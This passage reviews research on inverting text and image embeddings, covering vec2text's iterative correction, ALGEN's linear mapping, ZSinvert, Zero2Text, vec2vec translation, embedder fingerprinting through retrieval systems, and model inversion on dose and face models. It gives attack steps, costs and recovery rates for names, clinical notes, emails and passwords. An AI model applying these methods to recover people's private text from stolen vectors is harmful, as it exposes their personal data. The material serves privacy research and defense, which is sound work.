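In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) tried to recover the words in a sentence but left recovering their order as an open problem. Their simplest decoder makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for every word in the vocabulary. On embeddings from ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, 96% of the words it predicted were correct, but it found only 49% of the words in the sentences. A second decoder picks words one at a time, taking into account those already picked. Of its predictions, 77% were correct, and it found 72% of the words. Across four embedders, its F1 score ranged from 55 to 74.

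Song and Raghunathan trained this decoder on 200,000 sentences from the same collection of books as the private ones. When they trained it on 800,000 Wikipedia sentences instead, its F1 score on ALBERT fell only from 74 to 72, so the attacker doesn't need texts that closely resemble the private data.

Song and Raghunathan also considered an attacker who has the embedder's parameters and searches for words whose embedding matches the target, much as in gradient matching. The search recovered over half the words from a shallow embedder but almost none from BERT, which has 12 layers. They then trained a linear map from BERT's output to the average of the word vectors at its input, and searched for a small set of words whose vectors had that average. This raised the F1 score on BERT from 0.9% to 50%.

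Even a complete list of a sentence's words can leave its meaning ambiguous. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, give the example of "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice", which contain the same words. They also found that the two word-list decoders returned mostly common words such as "I" and "the" and recovered less than 3% of named entities, such as the names of people and places.

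The generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA) produces whole sentences from embeddings. It uses the language model GPT-2 as the decoder and puts the embedding where the first token's vector would normally go. During training, GPT-2 learns to predict each word of a sentence from the embedding and the words before it. Given a new embedding, the trained decoder writes a sentence one word at a time.

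GEIA recovered 28% to 56% of the named entities in casual conversations, depending on the embedder, and 15% to 18% in text based on Wikipedia. Its reconstructed sentences were fluent but often inexact. Reconstructions of a question about Fresno's population in 2010 usually referred to "the city", and seven of ten omitted the name.

Li and colleagues tested how much GPT-2 could guess without the embedding by giving another copy the earlier conversation and the first word of the next message. That copy had a ROUGE-1 score of 23, while GEIA scored between 60 and 72, so most of the words GEIA recovered came from the embedding.

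### How vec2text corrects its guesses

GEIA makes one attempt and stops. But an attacker who can query the embedder can also embed the guess and compare the result with the stolen vector. Morris and colleagues built their 2023 attack, vec2text, around this comparison:

1. A language model writes a first guess from the target embedding e. The model is T5-base, which takes a sequence of vectors as input, so a small network first expands e into 16 vectors of the right size.
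2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedder and receives its embedding, ê.
3. A second T5 model, the corrector, receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the text of the guess. It writes a revised text.
4. The attacker returns to step 2 with the revised text, for up to 50 rounds.

To train the corrector, the attacker runs the first model on the embeddings of the training passages, embeds the resulting guesses, and teaches the corrector to produce the true passage from each guess. The corrector learns to make only one correction, but it still works when the attacker applies it repeatedly.

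The attacker can also pursue several guesses at once, a technique called beam search. With a beam of eight, the corrector generates eight revisions of each of the eight guesses. The attacker embeds all 64 and keeps the eight whose embeddings are closest to e, so 50 rounds can take about 3,200 queries for one passage.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The table shows how the details changed from round to round.

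| Round | Cosine similarity to the target | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first guess) | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | painter and glass artist |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist |

The first guess had the right name. By round 3, the only error was a missing comma after "August". Omitting the comma changed the embedding slightly, and the corrector added it in round 4.

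### What vec2text recovers

For GTR-base, Morris and colleagues trained vec2text on 5 million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, they trained two versions on web passages from MS MARCO, a search dataset, with limits of 32 and 128 tokens. The slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics processors. At 2023 prices, OpenAI charged about $35 to embed 5 million passages of 70 tokens, so an individual could afford the attack. (Other attacks need few matching texts or none.)

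The table gives the percentage of passages that vec2text recovered word for word at each stage.

| Stage | GTR-base, 32 tokens | ada-002, about 32 tokens | ada-002, about 81 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| After 1 correction | 0 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| After 20 corrections | 40.2 | 15.0 | 3.2 |
| After 50 corrections | 40.6 | 14.8 | 3.4 |
| After 50 corrections with beam search | 92.0 | 60.9 | 8.0 |

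Without beam search, the last 30 rounds achieved almost nothing. Beam search at least doubled the rate in every column.

Recovery was much worse for the longer passages, though most of the words were still right, with a token F1 score of 84. Weaker feedback is a likelier reason than lack of space, because the embedding still has far more bits than the text needs. If an embedder averages its token vectors, one wrong word among 81 changes the average less than one among 32, so the corrector gets less information about the error. Morris and colleagues expect a more thorough search to recover more. They did not test passages longer than 128 tokens, though many embedders accept thousands.

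The attack also worked on text unlike its training data. Morris and colleagues tested the GTR-base decoder, trained on Wikipedia, on the clinical notes with fake names mentioned earlier. They cut the notes to 32 tokens and kept only those that contained a name. Vec2text recovered 94% of first names, 95% of last names and 89% of full names, but only 26% of the notes word for word. It had the most trouble with specific medical terms such as "hypoxic". It also got some names slightly wrong, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson".

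### Why feedback matters

To measure how much the attack depends on re-embedding, Morris and colleagues trained another corrector that receives the target embedding and the text of the guess, but not the guess's embedding. After 50 rounds without beam search, it recovered 4.2% of 32-token passages exactly. The normal corrector started at 1.5% and reached 52.0%. This is higher than the 40.6% in the table for the same number of rounds, so the rate seems to vary considerably between experiments. The corrector without feedback could still edit the text, but it gained no new information from one round to the next and soon stopped improving.

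The first guess has little effect on vec2text's accuracy. Starting from random tokens, vec2text recovered 50.0% of passages in 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% when it started from the trained model's guess. It did about as well when the first guess was the word "the" repeated 32 times. Nearly all the accuracy therefore comes from repeatedly comparing guesses with the target.

This dependence is also a practical weakness, because the attacker has to query the embedder throughout the attack, and its operator could limit those queries or notice an unusual number of them. Neither defense works if the attacker can download the embedder and run it privately, as with GTR-base.

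### Two attempts to reproduce the results

Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, found two errors in the original GTR-base experiment. About half (50.7%) of the test passages also appeared in the training data. The code skipped GTR-base's final layer, so vec2text learned to invert vectors that a properly built search system wouldn't store.

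Neither error changed the conclusion. Without the duplicated passages, the original decoder's exact-match rate fell only from 94.4% to 92.2%. When Zhuang and colleagues trained a new decoder on the correct vectors for half as long, it recovered 90.1%.

GTR-base was unusually easy to invert. Zhuang and colleagues trained vec2text against several other embedders and recovered between 12% and 64% of passages exactly. An important factor was how each embedder reduces its token vectors to one. Some average them, as GTR-base does, while others use only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. With BERT, the attack recovered 51.6% of passages from averages but only 11.7% from the marker's vector.

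After Zhuang and colleagues trained BERT for search, the gap was smaller, at 7.9 points (57.9% versus 50.0%). Search quality was almost the same with both methods, so using the marker could be a precaution that barely affects search. But the evidence is limited. The paper reports an exact-match rate for another embedder of 43.0% in one table and 54.6% in another, so the 7.9-point gap could partly reflect variation between training runs.

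Apart from GTR-base, SimLM had the highest rate, at 64.4%. Its developers had trained the marker's vector to help a weak decoder fill in missing words, which is similar to training it for inversion.

In 2025, Seputis and colleagues tested the decoders that Morris and colleagues had released, using 1,000 passages from each of the original datasets. They recovered 94.0% of 32-token passages from GTR-base and 8.1% of 81-token passages from ada-002, almost the same as the original figures. They couldn't check the original 60.9% figure for short passages because Morris and colleagues had not released the decoder that produced it. The 128-token decoder recovered only 4.8% of the short passages.

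That low score reflects a general sensitivity to length. Each decoder worked best on passages of the length it was trained on, and the 128-token decoder did poorly on 32-token passages even though they contain less text to recover. An attacker who doesn't know how long the original passages were may need several decoders.

Results were less consistent on other kinds of text. The table compares BLEU scores for ada-002 on some of the datasets Seputis and colleagues tested.

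| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| News-related tweets | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Climate claims | 73 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| Biomedical articles | 127 | 22.8 | 8.6 |

Most of the new scores that differed from the originals were lower. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original experiments used other versions of the decoder, and they found that some of those experiments tested as few as 90 passages. The original figures for unfamiliar text are therefore less reliable than those for the datasets used in training.

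Seputis and colleagues also tried to recover passwords from a 2015 leak. The decoder for ada-002 wasn't trained specifically on passwords, yet it recovered 36% of the weak ones exactly, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the strong ones. A password such as "sandy13" has little meaning, so the embedding must preserve some spelling as well as meaning. The GTR-base decoder recovered none. Seputis and colleagues couldn't explain this but suggest that the decoder had too little training data. They embedded each password on its own, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker could recover one from the middle of a document.

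### Newer commercial embedders

Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text decoders for GTR-base, Mistral's mistral-embed, and text-embedding-3-small, a newer OpenAI embedder than ada-002. They trained on about 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and tested each decoder on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters from each of five categories. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

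| Category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Computer code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

GTR-base also scored far lower than before, so these numbers, though much lower than 92%, don't show that embedders have become safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections and did not use beam search, which had raised GTR-base's rate from 41% to 92% in the original experiments. They also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens and tested on much shorter texts, a mismatch that hurt the ada-002 decoder in the 2025 reproduction. A more determined attacker would probably recover more text.

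The embedders differ in training and design as well as embedding length, so these results don't establish that text-embedding-3-small leaks the most because its embeddings are the longest (1,536 numbers, against 1,024 for mistral-embed and 768 for GTR-base). On paraphrased instructions, GTR-base had a higher BLEU score than mistral-embed (24.4 against 13.8) despite its shorter embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes say that separating the effect of length from the other differences would require testing one embedder at several lengths.

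Elaasar and Lopes warn against treating the results as a general ranking. They tested one attack, trained each decoder once, and calculated no margins of error. They didn't measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details. The health-related texts were requests typed to a chatbot, chosen because they contained words such as "doctor" or "symptom", so the 47.4% figure can't be applied to patient records.

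Training the decoders for all three embedders took about 155 hours on five GPUs. That is more than Morris and colleagues needed, but a small company or a criminal group could still afford it.

### A decoder that never checks its guesses

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) tries to remove the need for queries during the attack. The decoder starts with 32 blank positions and predicts all their tokens at once. It can then blank out its lowest-confidence predictions and predict those tokens again, using the others as context. The target embedding controls how much each layer of the decoder scales and shifts its values.

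The process takes eight passes through the decoder, without re-embedding any guesses. The attacker still needs the embedder to produce training data before the attack, in this case embeddings of 2 million texts in several languages. After that, the attacker sends no queries that the embedder's operator could limit or detect.

Xiao's main result when announcing the method in February 2026 was recovering 81.3% of tokens from embeddings made by Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, an open embedder. According to a later version of the paper, this figure was measured on the decoder's training data, so it doesn't show how well the method works on new texts. The decoder also reached this figure by filling in the blanks one at a time from left to right, which is slower than predicting them all at once.

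The best exact-match rate in the paper is 13.1%, and it is unclear whether that test used texts that were not in the training data. The embedding contributes, since a similar model without it got only 2.1% of tokens right. But the method is far less accurate than vec2text was on GTR-base.

Xiao attributes the difference to the decoder's lack of feedback on whether its text has the right embedding. This fits Morris and colleagues' experiment, in which the corrector without feedback recovered only 4.2% of passages. The comparison is loose, however, because the two attacks targeted different embedders and were trained on different texts.

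An attacker might be able to check guesses without querying the real embedder by training an imitation of it. Both papers suggest this, but neither tested it.

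## Inverting embeddings with few or no matching texts

Vec2text learns from millions of texts paired with their embeddings. An attacker can buy these pairs cheaply for a public embedder. If a company has trained its own embedder or limits how many texts outsiders can embed, the pairs are much harder to get, and the attacker may have only a few leaked ones. Each decoder works for just one embedder, so the attacker must train a new decoder for each. For text-embedding-3-small, Elaasar and Lopes had to store 192 GB of first guesses to train the corrector.

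Several newer attacks need far fewer matching texts, or none. The table compares what they require from the victim's embedder.

| Attack | Matching pairs of text and vector | Queries for each text it inverts |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | Millions | Up to about 3,200 |
| TEIA | About 8,000 | None |
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000 | None |
| ZSinvert | None | Up to about 290,000 |
| Zero2Text | None | About 2,180 |
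| vec2vec | None, but tens of thousands of unmatched vectors | None |

### Mapping stolen vectors into a familiar space

Two embedders give the same text different vectors, often with different numbers of dimensions. If the attacker can convert the victim's vectors into those of an embedder they control, they can use a decoder trained entirely on public text. In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) trained such a decoder, based on Google's open language model FLAN-T5, on 150,000 texts in three hours on one GPU.

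The conversion is a matrix W, which the attacker fits to a small number of texts whose vectors from the victim's embedder are known:

1. Embed the same texts with the attacker's own embedder. Let V be the matrix whose rows are the victim's vectors, and A the matrix whose rows are the attacker's.
2. Find the W that minimises Σ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖², the total squared distance between the converted vectors and the attacker's. Setting the derivative to zero gives VᵀVW = VᵀA, so W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA.
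3. Multiply each stolen vector by W and give the result to the decoder.

Suppose each vector is a single number, and two texts have vectors 1 and 2 in the victim's embedding space and 2 and 5 in the attacker's. Then VᵀV is 1² + 2² = 5 and VᵀA is 1·2 + 2·5 = 12, so W is 12/5 = 2.4. The map converts 1 to 2.4 and 2 to 4.8, which is as close to 2 and 5 as multiplying by one number can get.

The inverse in step 2 exists only if there are at least as many pairs as there are numbers in each of the victim's vectors. Vectors from OpenAI's ada-002 have 1,536 numbers, so with 1,000 pairs many different maps fit perfectly. The standard remedy, the Moore-Penrose inverse, selects the map with the smallest entries.

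The table gives ROUGE-L scores for 200 web texts and 1,000 pairs. For vec2text, it shows the better of the results with and without the corrector.

| Victim's embedder | ALGEN | Vec2text with 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 45.8 | 17.4 |
| GTR | 38.3 | 10.3 |
| ada-002 | 41.5 | not tested |
| text-embedding-3-large | 41.3 | not tested |

Random vectors scored 7.1. The decoder scored only 54.2 on the attacker's own embeddings, which need no conversion, so a better decoder would probably help more than a better map.

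Chen and colleagues also say that one pair is enough for a "partially successful" attack, with a ROUGE-L of about 10. This is barely above the score for random vectors because, with one pair, W converts every stolen vector into a multiple of the same vector, the attacker's embedding of the known text. The decoder therefore gets almost no information about the other texts. With 30 pairs, the score exceeded 20.

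The scores also depend on the kind of text. On search passages from MS MARCO, ALGEN scored 24.2 for ada-002 with a decoder trained on similar passages, and 19.1 with one trained on other web text. It recovered few specific facts even from the web texts in the table. For the OpenAI embedder, its F1 score was 22 for named entities overall, 34 for organisations and 14 for dates.

The decoder often writes in the language it was trained on, even when the stolen vectors represent text in another language. For example, a French phrase about an organic compound containing only carbon was decoded as "a chemical compound composed of carbon". Such outputs score low on ROUGE-L, but the attacker can read them without a translator.

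An earlier attack, the transferable embedding inversion attack (TEIA) by Yu-Hsiang Huang and colleagues (2024), uses leaked pairs of texts and embeddings to train an imitation of the victim's embedder. Mu and colleagues cite it as evidence that attackers can extract sensitive text without reproducing the target system. TEIA's scores are modest, though. Raelijohn and colleagues report a ROUGE-L of 22.3 on one dataset embedded by an OpenAI model and 12.7 on news articles, compared with 14.3 and 6.1 for the older GEIA attack in the same tests.

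### Letting a language model propose the words

An attacker who can query the embedder doesn't need any pairs. ZSinvert, the attack that Zhang and colleagues used on the Enron emails, takes its suggestions from an ordinary language model:

1. Give the model the prompt "tell me a story" and have it propose 30 likely first tokens.
2. Extend each of these beginnings with the 30 tokens that the model considers most likely to come next.
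3. Embed all the extended texts and keep the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the text is long enough.
4. Start again with a prompt asking for a sentence similar to the best result so far.
5. Give the results to a correction model, which predicts the original text, and use its output in the next prompt.

The language model proposes plausible English continuations, and the search uses the embedder to choose which ones to keep. Zhang and colleagues trained the correction model once, in ten minutes, on reconstructions of 400 MS MARCO passages from one embedder, Contriever. The same correction model also improved results for the other embedders.

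The table shows token F1 scores for MS MARCO passages and Enron emails, both cut to 32 tokens. The last column gives the share of email reconstructions in which GPT-4 found a leak. Zhang and colleagues did not use the correction model on the emails.

| Embedder | MS MARCO, before correction | MS MARCO, after correction | Enron | Enron leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 59.0 | 59.5 | 63.9 | 86% |
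| GTE | 38.1 | 52.9 | 34.8 | 82% |
| GTR | 31.8 | 54.4 | 30.0 | 88% |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 23.0 | 50.4 | 21.6 | 92% |

A reconstruction with a token F1 above 50 can preserve important details. One reproduced both numbers from a passage saying that removing a 45-foot tree costs around $450. But the correction model was trained and tested on the same collection, so it may help less with other kinds of text. It also doesn't take the stolen embedding as input, and its changes lowered the cosine similarity between the reconstruction's embedding and the stolen one for every embedder, from 0.90 to 0.81 for GTE-Qwen2.

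The leakage figures are a limited measure because GPT-4 counted any information about the original text as a leak. They are a poor guide to how much of the wording was recovered, since the embedder with the lowest F1 had the highest leakage.

Zhang and colleagues report no control in which the judge compares an email with the reconstruction of a different one, so it is unclear how often GPT-4 would output "yes" for two business emails that merely share a greeting or a topic. The judge also had access to the original email, which a thief wouldn't have when interpreting a garbled reconstruction. In one example, the reconstruction of an email congratulating someone on a promotion to "MD" kept "MD", but a thief might take it for a medical degree. A stricter test would give the judge only the reconstruction and ask specific questions, such as who had been promoted and to what position.

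Zhang and colleagues' claim that ZSinvert needs many fewer queries than vec2text is true only for a small number of texts. ZSinvert keeps 30 beginnings and tries 30 tokens after each, so it embeds up to 900 texts per token, or about 29,000 for a 32-token passage. The first search and nine rounds of refinement bring the total to about 290,000 per passage. After fewer than 20 passages, the attacker has sent more queries than the 5 million needed to train vec2text. The query count matters less if the attacker can download the embedder, since a passage then takes only 90 seconds on one GPU.

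### Refitting the map during the search

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of queries by combining this kind of search with a map between embedders. A language model generates up to 1,000 varied candidates for the next token, and the attacker embeds the resulting texts with a local embedder. A matrix W converts these embeddings into estimates of the ones the victim's embedder would produce. The attacker sends only the most promising texts to the victim's embedder and uses the returned vectors to refit W before choosing which texts to extend.

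The map goes from the attacker's space to the victim's, the opposite direction from ALGEN's. Let the rows of E be the local embeddings of all texts queried so far, and the rows of Ẽ the victim's embeddings of the same texts. The attacker minimises Σ‖eᵢW − ẽᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖², which gives W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹EᵀẼ, where I is the identity matrix.

This is ridge regression. Adding λI ensures that the inverse exists even when there are fewer texts than numbers in a vector, as there are early in the search. It also shrinks W slightly, which makes W less sensitive to individual texts. With λ = 0.1, the value Kim and colleagues used, W in the earlier one-number example is 12/5.1 ≈ 2.35 instead of 2.4.

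The attacker ranks the candidates by adding the language model's score to each candidate's estimated similarity to the target. The similarity gets more weight when W's latest predictions have been accurate.

The map only has to be accurate for texts resembling the current target, which is easier than finding one that works for all texts. Kim and colleagues checked the map's accuracy by converting embeddings of the true texts, which were medical abstracts from PubMed. For text-embedding-3-small, the average cosine similarity to the correct vector was 0.61 with Zero2Text's map and 0.32 with ALGEN's.

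The table compares reconstructions from text-embedding-3-large. BLEU-2 is BLEU calculated only from single words and pairs of adjacent words.

| Attack | MS MARCO, ROUGE-L | MS MARCO, BLEU-2 | PubMed, ROUGE-L | PubMed, BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero2Text | 26.1 | 16.4 | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| ALGEN | 14.8 | 2.4 | 13.9 | 2.0 |
| Vec2text, without corrector | 9.2 | 2.6 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| TEIA | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 0.9 |

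Replacing the local embedder with a larger one raised Zero2Text's ROUGE-L on MS MARCO to 29.2. In one test on a different embedder, Zero2Text reconstructed a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, and got the protocol's name and purpose right. ALGEN's reconstruction of the same passage described a "modular solution for building data structures".

Kim and colleagues gave the other attacks only 1,000 training pairs, drawn from a different collection of texts. This is a fair test for an attacker who can't get more, but vec2text normally trains on millions. They also tested vec2text with more queries, but used them for a longer search with the same poorly trained decoder. The results don't show that Zero2Text is better than a fully trained vec2text, which recovered most short passages word for word in earlier experiments.

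Zero2Text also used far more queries than ALGEN. It sent an average of 2,180 texts to the embedder for each one it reconstructed, or about 436,000 for a test set of 200, while ALGEN needed 1,000 in total. Most of Zero2Text's queries are short, averaging about six tokens, so they cost little, but the number grows with every text the attacker wants to read. ALGEN can't catch up by using more queries, because its scores began to level off when Kim and colleagues gave it up to 5,000 pairs.

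### Translating vectors from an unknown embedder

Jha and colleagues assume an attacker who has only a set of vectors and can't query the embedder that produced them. Their attack, vec2vec, learns to translate these vectors into the space of an embedder the attacker has, without any examples of the same text embedded by both embedders.

This relies on different embedders arranging texts in similar ways. Suppose two people each map a different random half of a country's towns, without names, and one map is rotated. Someone could still line up the maps by matching the coastline and the clusters of towns. Jha and colleagues conjecture that text embedders trained with similar objectives share enough structure for a computer to line up their vectors in the same way.

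The translator is a neural network that converts vectors from either embedder into a shared space, and from there into either embedder's own space. If F₁ translates from the unknown embedder to the known one and F₂ translates back, the training combines four signals:

- **Realistic output.** A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Other discriminators do the same in the shared space.
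- **Reconstruction.** A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own embedder's space should be unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency.** A vector translated to the other embedder and back should also be unchanged, so training reduces ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
- **Preserved relationships.** Two texts should be as similar after translation as before, so training reduces the squared difference between xᵢ·xⱼ and F₁(xᵢ)·F₁(xⱼ).

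The first signal isn't enough by itself, because a translator could turn every vector into a realistic one that belongs to the wrong text. In one test, 91% of translated vectors were closest to the correct text's real vector. That share fell to about zero when Jha and colleagues removed cycle consistency, the constraint that preserves relationships between vectors, or the discriminators in the shared space.

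Each translator was trained on a million vectors from each of its two embedders, with the two sets coming from different passages in Natural Questions, a dataset of search questions and Wikipedia answers. The table shows how often a translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any other, for pairs of text embedders built on different underlying models.

| Texts | Vectors to choose from | Correct vector was closest |
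|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |

Embedders built on the same underlying model, such as BERT, are a less interesting case because their vectors were already compatible. On Natural Questions, the closest vector was nearly always the correct match, even without translation.

Because finding the right vector in a list is easier than recovering a text, Jha and colleagues also tested what a thief could learn from the translated vectors. For each medical record, they picked the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions. When the vectors were translated between embedders with different underlying models, at least one of the ten was correct for 9–36% of records, compared with 3–20% without translation.

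They then ran ZSinvert on translated vectors from 50 Enron emails. For the best pair of embedders, GPT-4o found leaks in 80% of the reconstructions, but it was answering the same lenient yes-or-no question as before. An email with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline" was reconstructed as a text about emails discussing an employee's complaint to the public. The attack can therefore reveal a document's topic and sometimes a name, but it doesn't reliably recover the wording.

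The attacker needs a large database of vectors from the unknown embedder. With a million vectors from the known embedder and 10,000 from the unknown one, the correct vector was closest 1% of the time. When the number from the unknown embedder increased to 50,000, the correct vector was closest 81% of the time.

Training is also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs between embedders with different underlying models reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. Jha and colleagues chose the best of several runs for their main results. A real attacker has no matching pairs for measuring accuracy, so they would have to judge a run by its training losses or by whether the reconstructed texts make sense.

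The experiments don't fully reproduce a theft. The translators tested on tweets and medical records were trained on Natural Questions vectors, which an attacker couldn't obtain from an embedder they can't query. Someone who stole a medical vector database would have to train on the stolen vectors and whatever public text resembles the records. The results on Natural Questions are closer to this situation, but the attacker's texts came from the same source as the hidden ones, which is the most favourable case for the attacker. The later *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embeddings with linear transformations.

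### Identifying the embedder

If the unknown embedder turns out to be a public model, the attacker can query it and doesn't need to translate the stolen vectors. Their length is an obvious clue to which model produced them. Of the 13 open embedders that Raelijohn and colleagues studied, six produce vectors of 768 numbers and only one produces vectors of 2,560.

Their embedding inference attack, published in July 2026, needs only a search system that shows users which public documents it retrieved, not the vectors. The attacker builds a copy of the system for each candidate embedder and sends the same question to the real system and the copies. The attacker then compares the retrieved documents, ignoring their order, and eliminates every candidate whose copy retrieves a different set.

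Raelijohn and colleagues generated 7,433 questions about MS MARCO passages and had the system return three documents for each. Of these questions, 1,249 could each distinguish all 13 embedders on their own. With five documents, which give the embedders more opportunity to differ, the number rose to 4,547. An attacker asking random questions usually needed only a few.

Meaningless strings of letters and instructions such as "Short answer only" also worked. In tests on AnythingLLM, an open-source program for retrieval-augmented generation, the language model generally refused to answer the meaningless strings, but the program still displayed the documents it had retrieved. The attack still worked when a second model re-ranked the results.

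A system can discard documents that aren't similar enough to the question. With a minimum cosine similarity of 0.6, only 194 of the generated questions distinguished all the embedders, and none of the meaningless strings did. But the threshold reduced the share of relevant documents that one embedder, LaBSE, retrieved among its first thousand results from 54% to 2%. Another, e5-large-v2, retrieved as many relevant documents as before because none of its results fell below the threshold, so the threshold probably gives it little protection.

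The attack can identify an embedder only if it is on the attacker's list of candidates. If the embedder is a company's private model, a careful attacker would rule out every candidate and still need leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, or a method such as vec2vec.

### Images without a training set

Attackers can also invert embeddings of images. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* cites several networks trained to reconstruct faces from the embeddings of two standard face recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace. Such attacks usually require an auxiliary dataset, such as a collection of other people's faces.

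Qin, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Risks of Data-Free Feature Vector Inversion Attacks Against Vector Databases*, removed the need for an auxiliary dataset by working backwards from outputs to generate synthetic inputs, which they used to train the inversion network. They found that the technique also improves attacks that have such a dataset.

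## How the two attacks relate to model inversion and to each other

The term "model inversion" is older than research on gradient inversion and embedding inversion. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced it for an attack on a model that predicts drug doses. In model inversion, the attacker starts from a trained model, which may have learned from thousands of records, and usually has no gradient or embedding of the particular record they want.

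### From drug doses to faces

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes. Researchers have published linear models that predict a patient's dose from age, height, medical history and these genes. Fredrikson and colleagues considered an attacker who has such a model, knows a patient's dose and background, and wants to learn the patient's genes. The attacker runs the model once for each possible genetic variant and compares the predicted doses with the real one, giving more weight to common variants.

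Suppose 45%, 35% and 20% of patients have variants 1, 2 and 3 of a gene. For a patient of a certain age and height, the model predicts daily doses of 6, 5 and 3 milligrams for the three variants, and the patient takes 3.2 milligrams. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 milligram, the probability of each variant is proportional to its frequency times exp(−(3.2 − predicted dose)²/2). These products are 0.009, 0.069 and 0.196, so the probability that the patient has variant 3 is about 71%, although it is the rarest variant.

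In the real experiment, the attack identified a genetic marker with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% without the model. It was only about 4 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients. So most of what the attacker learned came from the general relationship between genes and dose, which also holds for people who never gave the researchers any data.

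There are too many possible photographs to try each one, so *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) used a search instead. It attacked face recognition networks trained on seven pictures of each of 40 people. These networks take a picture and output a confidence for each name. The attack starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the confidence for one name.

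Fredrikson and colleagues showed online workers each reconstructed face beside five photographs and asked them to pick the same person or answer that nobody matched. For the simplest network, the workers were right 75% of the time, and when the person was present, they picked the right photograph up to 87% of the time. Random guessing would be right less than 20% of the time. The network had never trained on the correct photograph, so the test measured whether the reconstruction looked like the person, not whether it matched a training picture.

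The simplest network has one weight per pixel for each name and no hidden layers. Each training step adds a small multiple of a person's pictures to that person's weights and subtracts small multiples of everyone else's pictures. Apart from their starting values, the final weights are a blend of the person's seven pictures minus a blend of the other 273. The attack brightens the pixels where one person's weights are higher than other people's, so it produces an image of this blend.

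### Adding an image generator

On deep networks, the same search often produces images that look like noise, although the network classifies them with high confidence. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, avoided this by restricting the search to pictures that an image generator G can produce. They trained the generator on public photographs of people who weren't in the private dataset, together with a second network, D, that scores how realistic a picture is. The attacker then looks for the latent vector z that minimises

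−D(G(z)) − 100·log C(G(z)),

where C is the probability that the target network gives to the chosen person. They ran the search from five random starting points and kept the result with the highest probability. On a state-of-the-art face recognition network, this improved identification accuracy by about 75% over the 2015 method.

Jeon and colleagues' gradient attack also searches a generator's latent space, but it compares each candidate with the gradient of a private batch. In Zhang, Jia and colleagues' formula, the only information about the target is a name. One name out of 1,000 provides about 10 bits, so the rest of the information in the image has to come from the trained network and the generator.

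Later attacks mostly improved the generator or reduced the access they need. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to April 2026, reports that attackers can now use ready-made generators and reconstruct faces at 224×224 pixels, up from 64×64. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes BREP-MI, an attack that needs only the predicted name, without a confidence score. It samples points on a small sphere around its current latent vector and generates a picture from each. If the network gives every picture the right name, the attack enlarges the sphere. Otherwise, it moves away from the points whose pictures got the wrong name. This leads it towards the middle of the region that the network assigns to the person, where a typical picture of them probably lies.

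### Why the result is a typical member of the class

Model inversion usually recovers what the members of a class have in common. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) argues that the result resembles the training data only if all members of the class look alike. In face recognition, each class is one person, so its members look alike and a typical picture is enough to identify that person. But if the class is "pneumonia" and contains X-rays of 1,000 patients, a typical X-ray doesn't reveal any of them. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) similarly objects to calling model inversion a violation of the training data's privacy, except in cases of extreme overfitting, where one training example makes up the whole class. *GAMIN* (2019) describes the usual output as an average of the class's features, which reveals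 more if the pictures vary little, for instance because they all show a face from the same angle.

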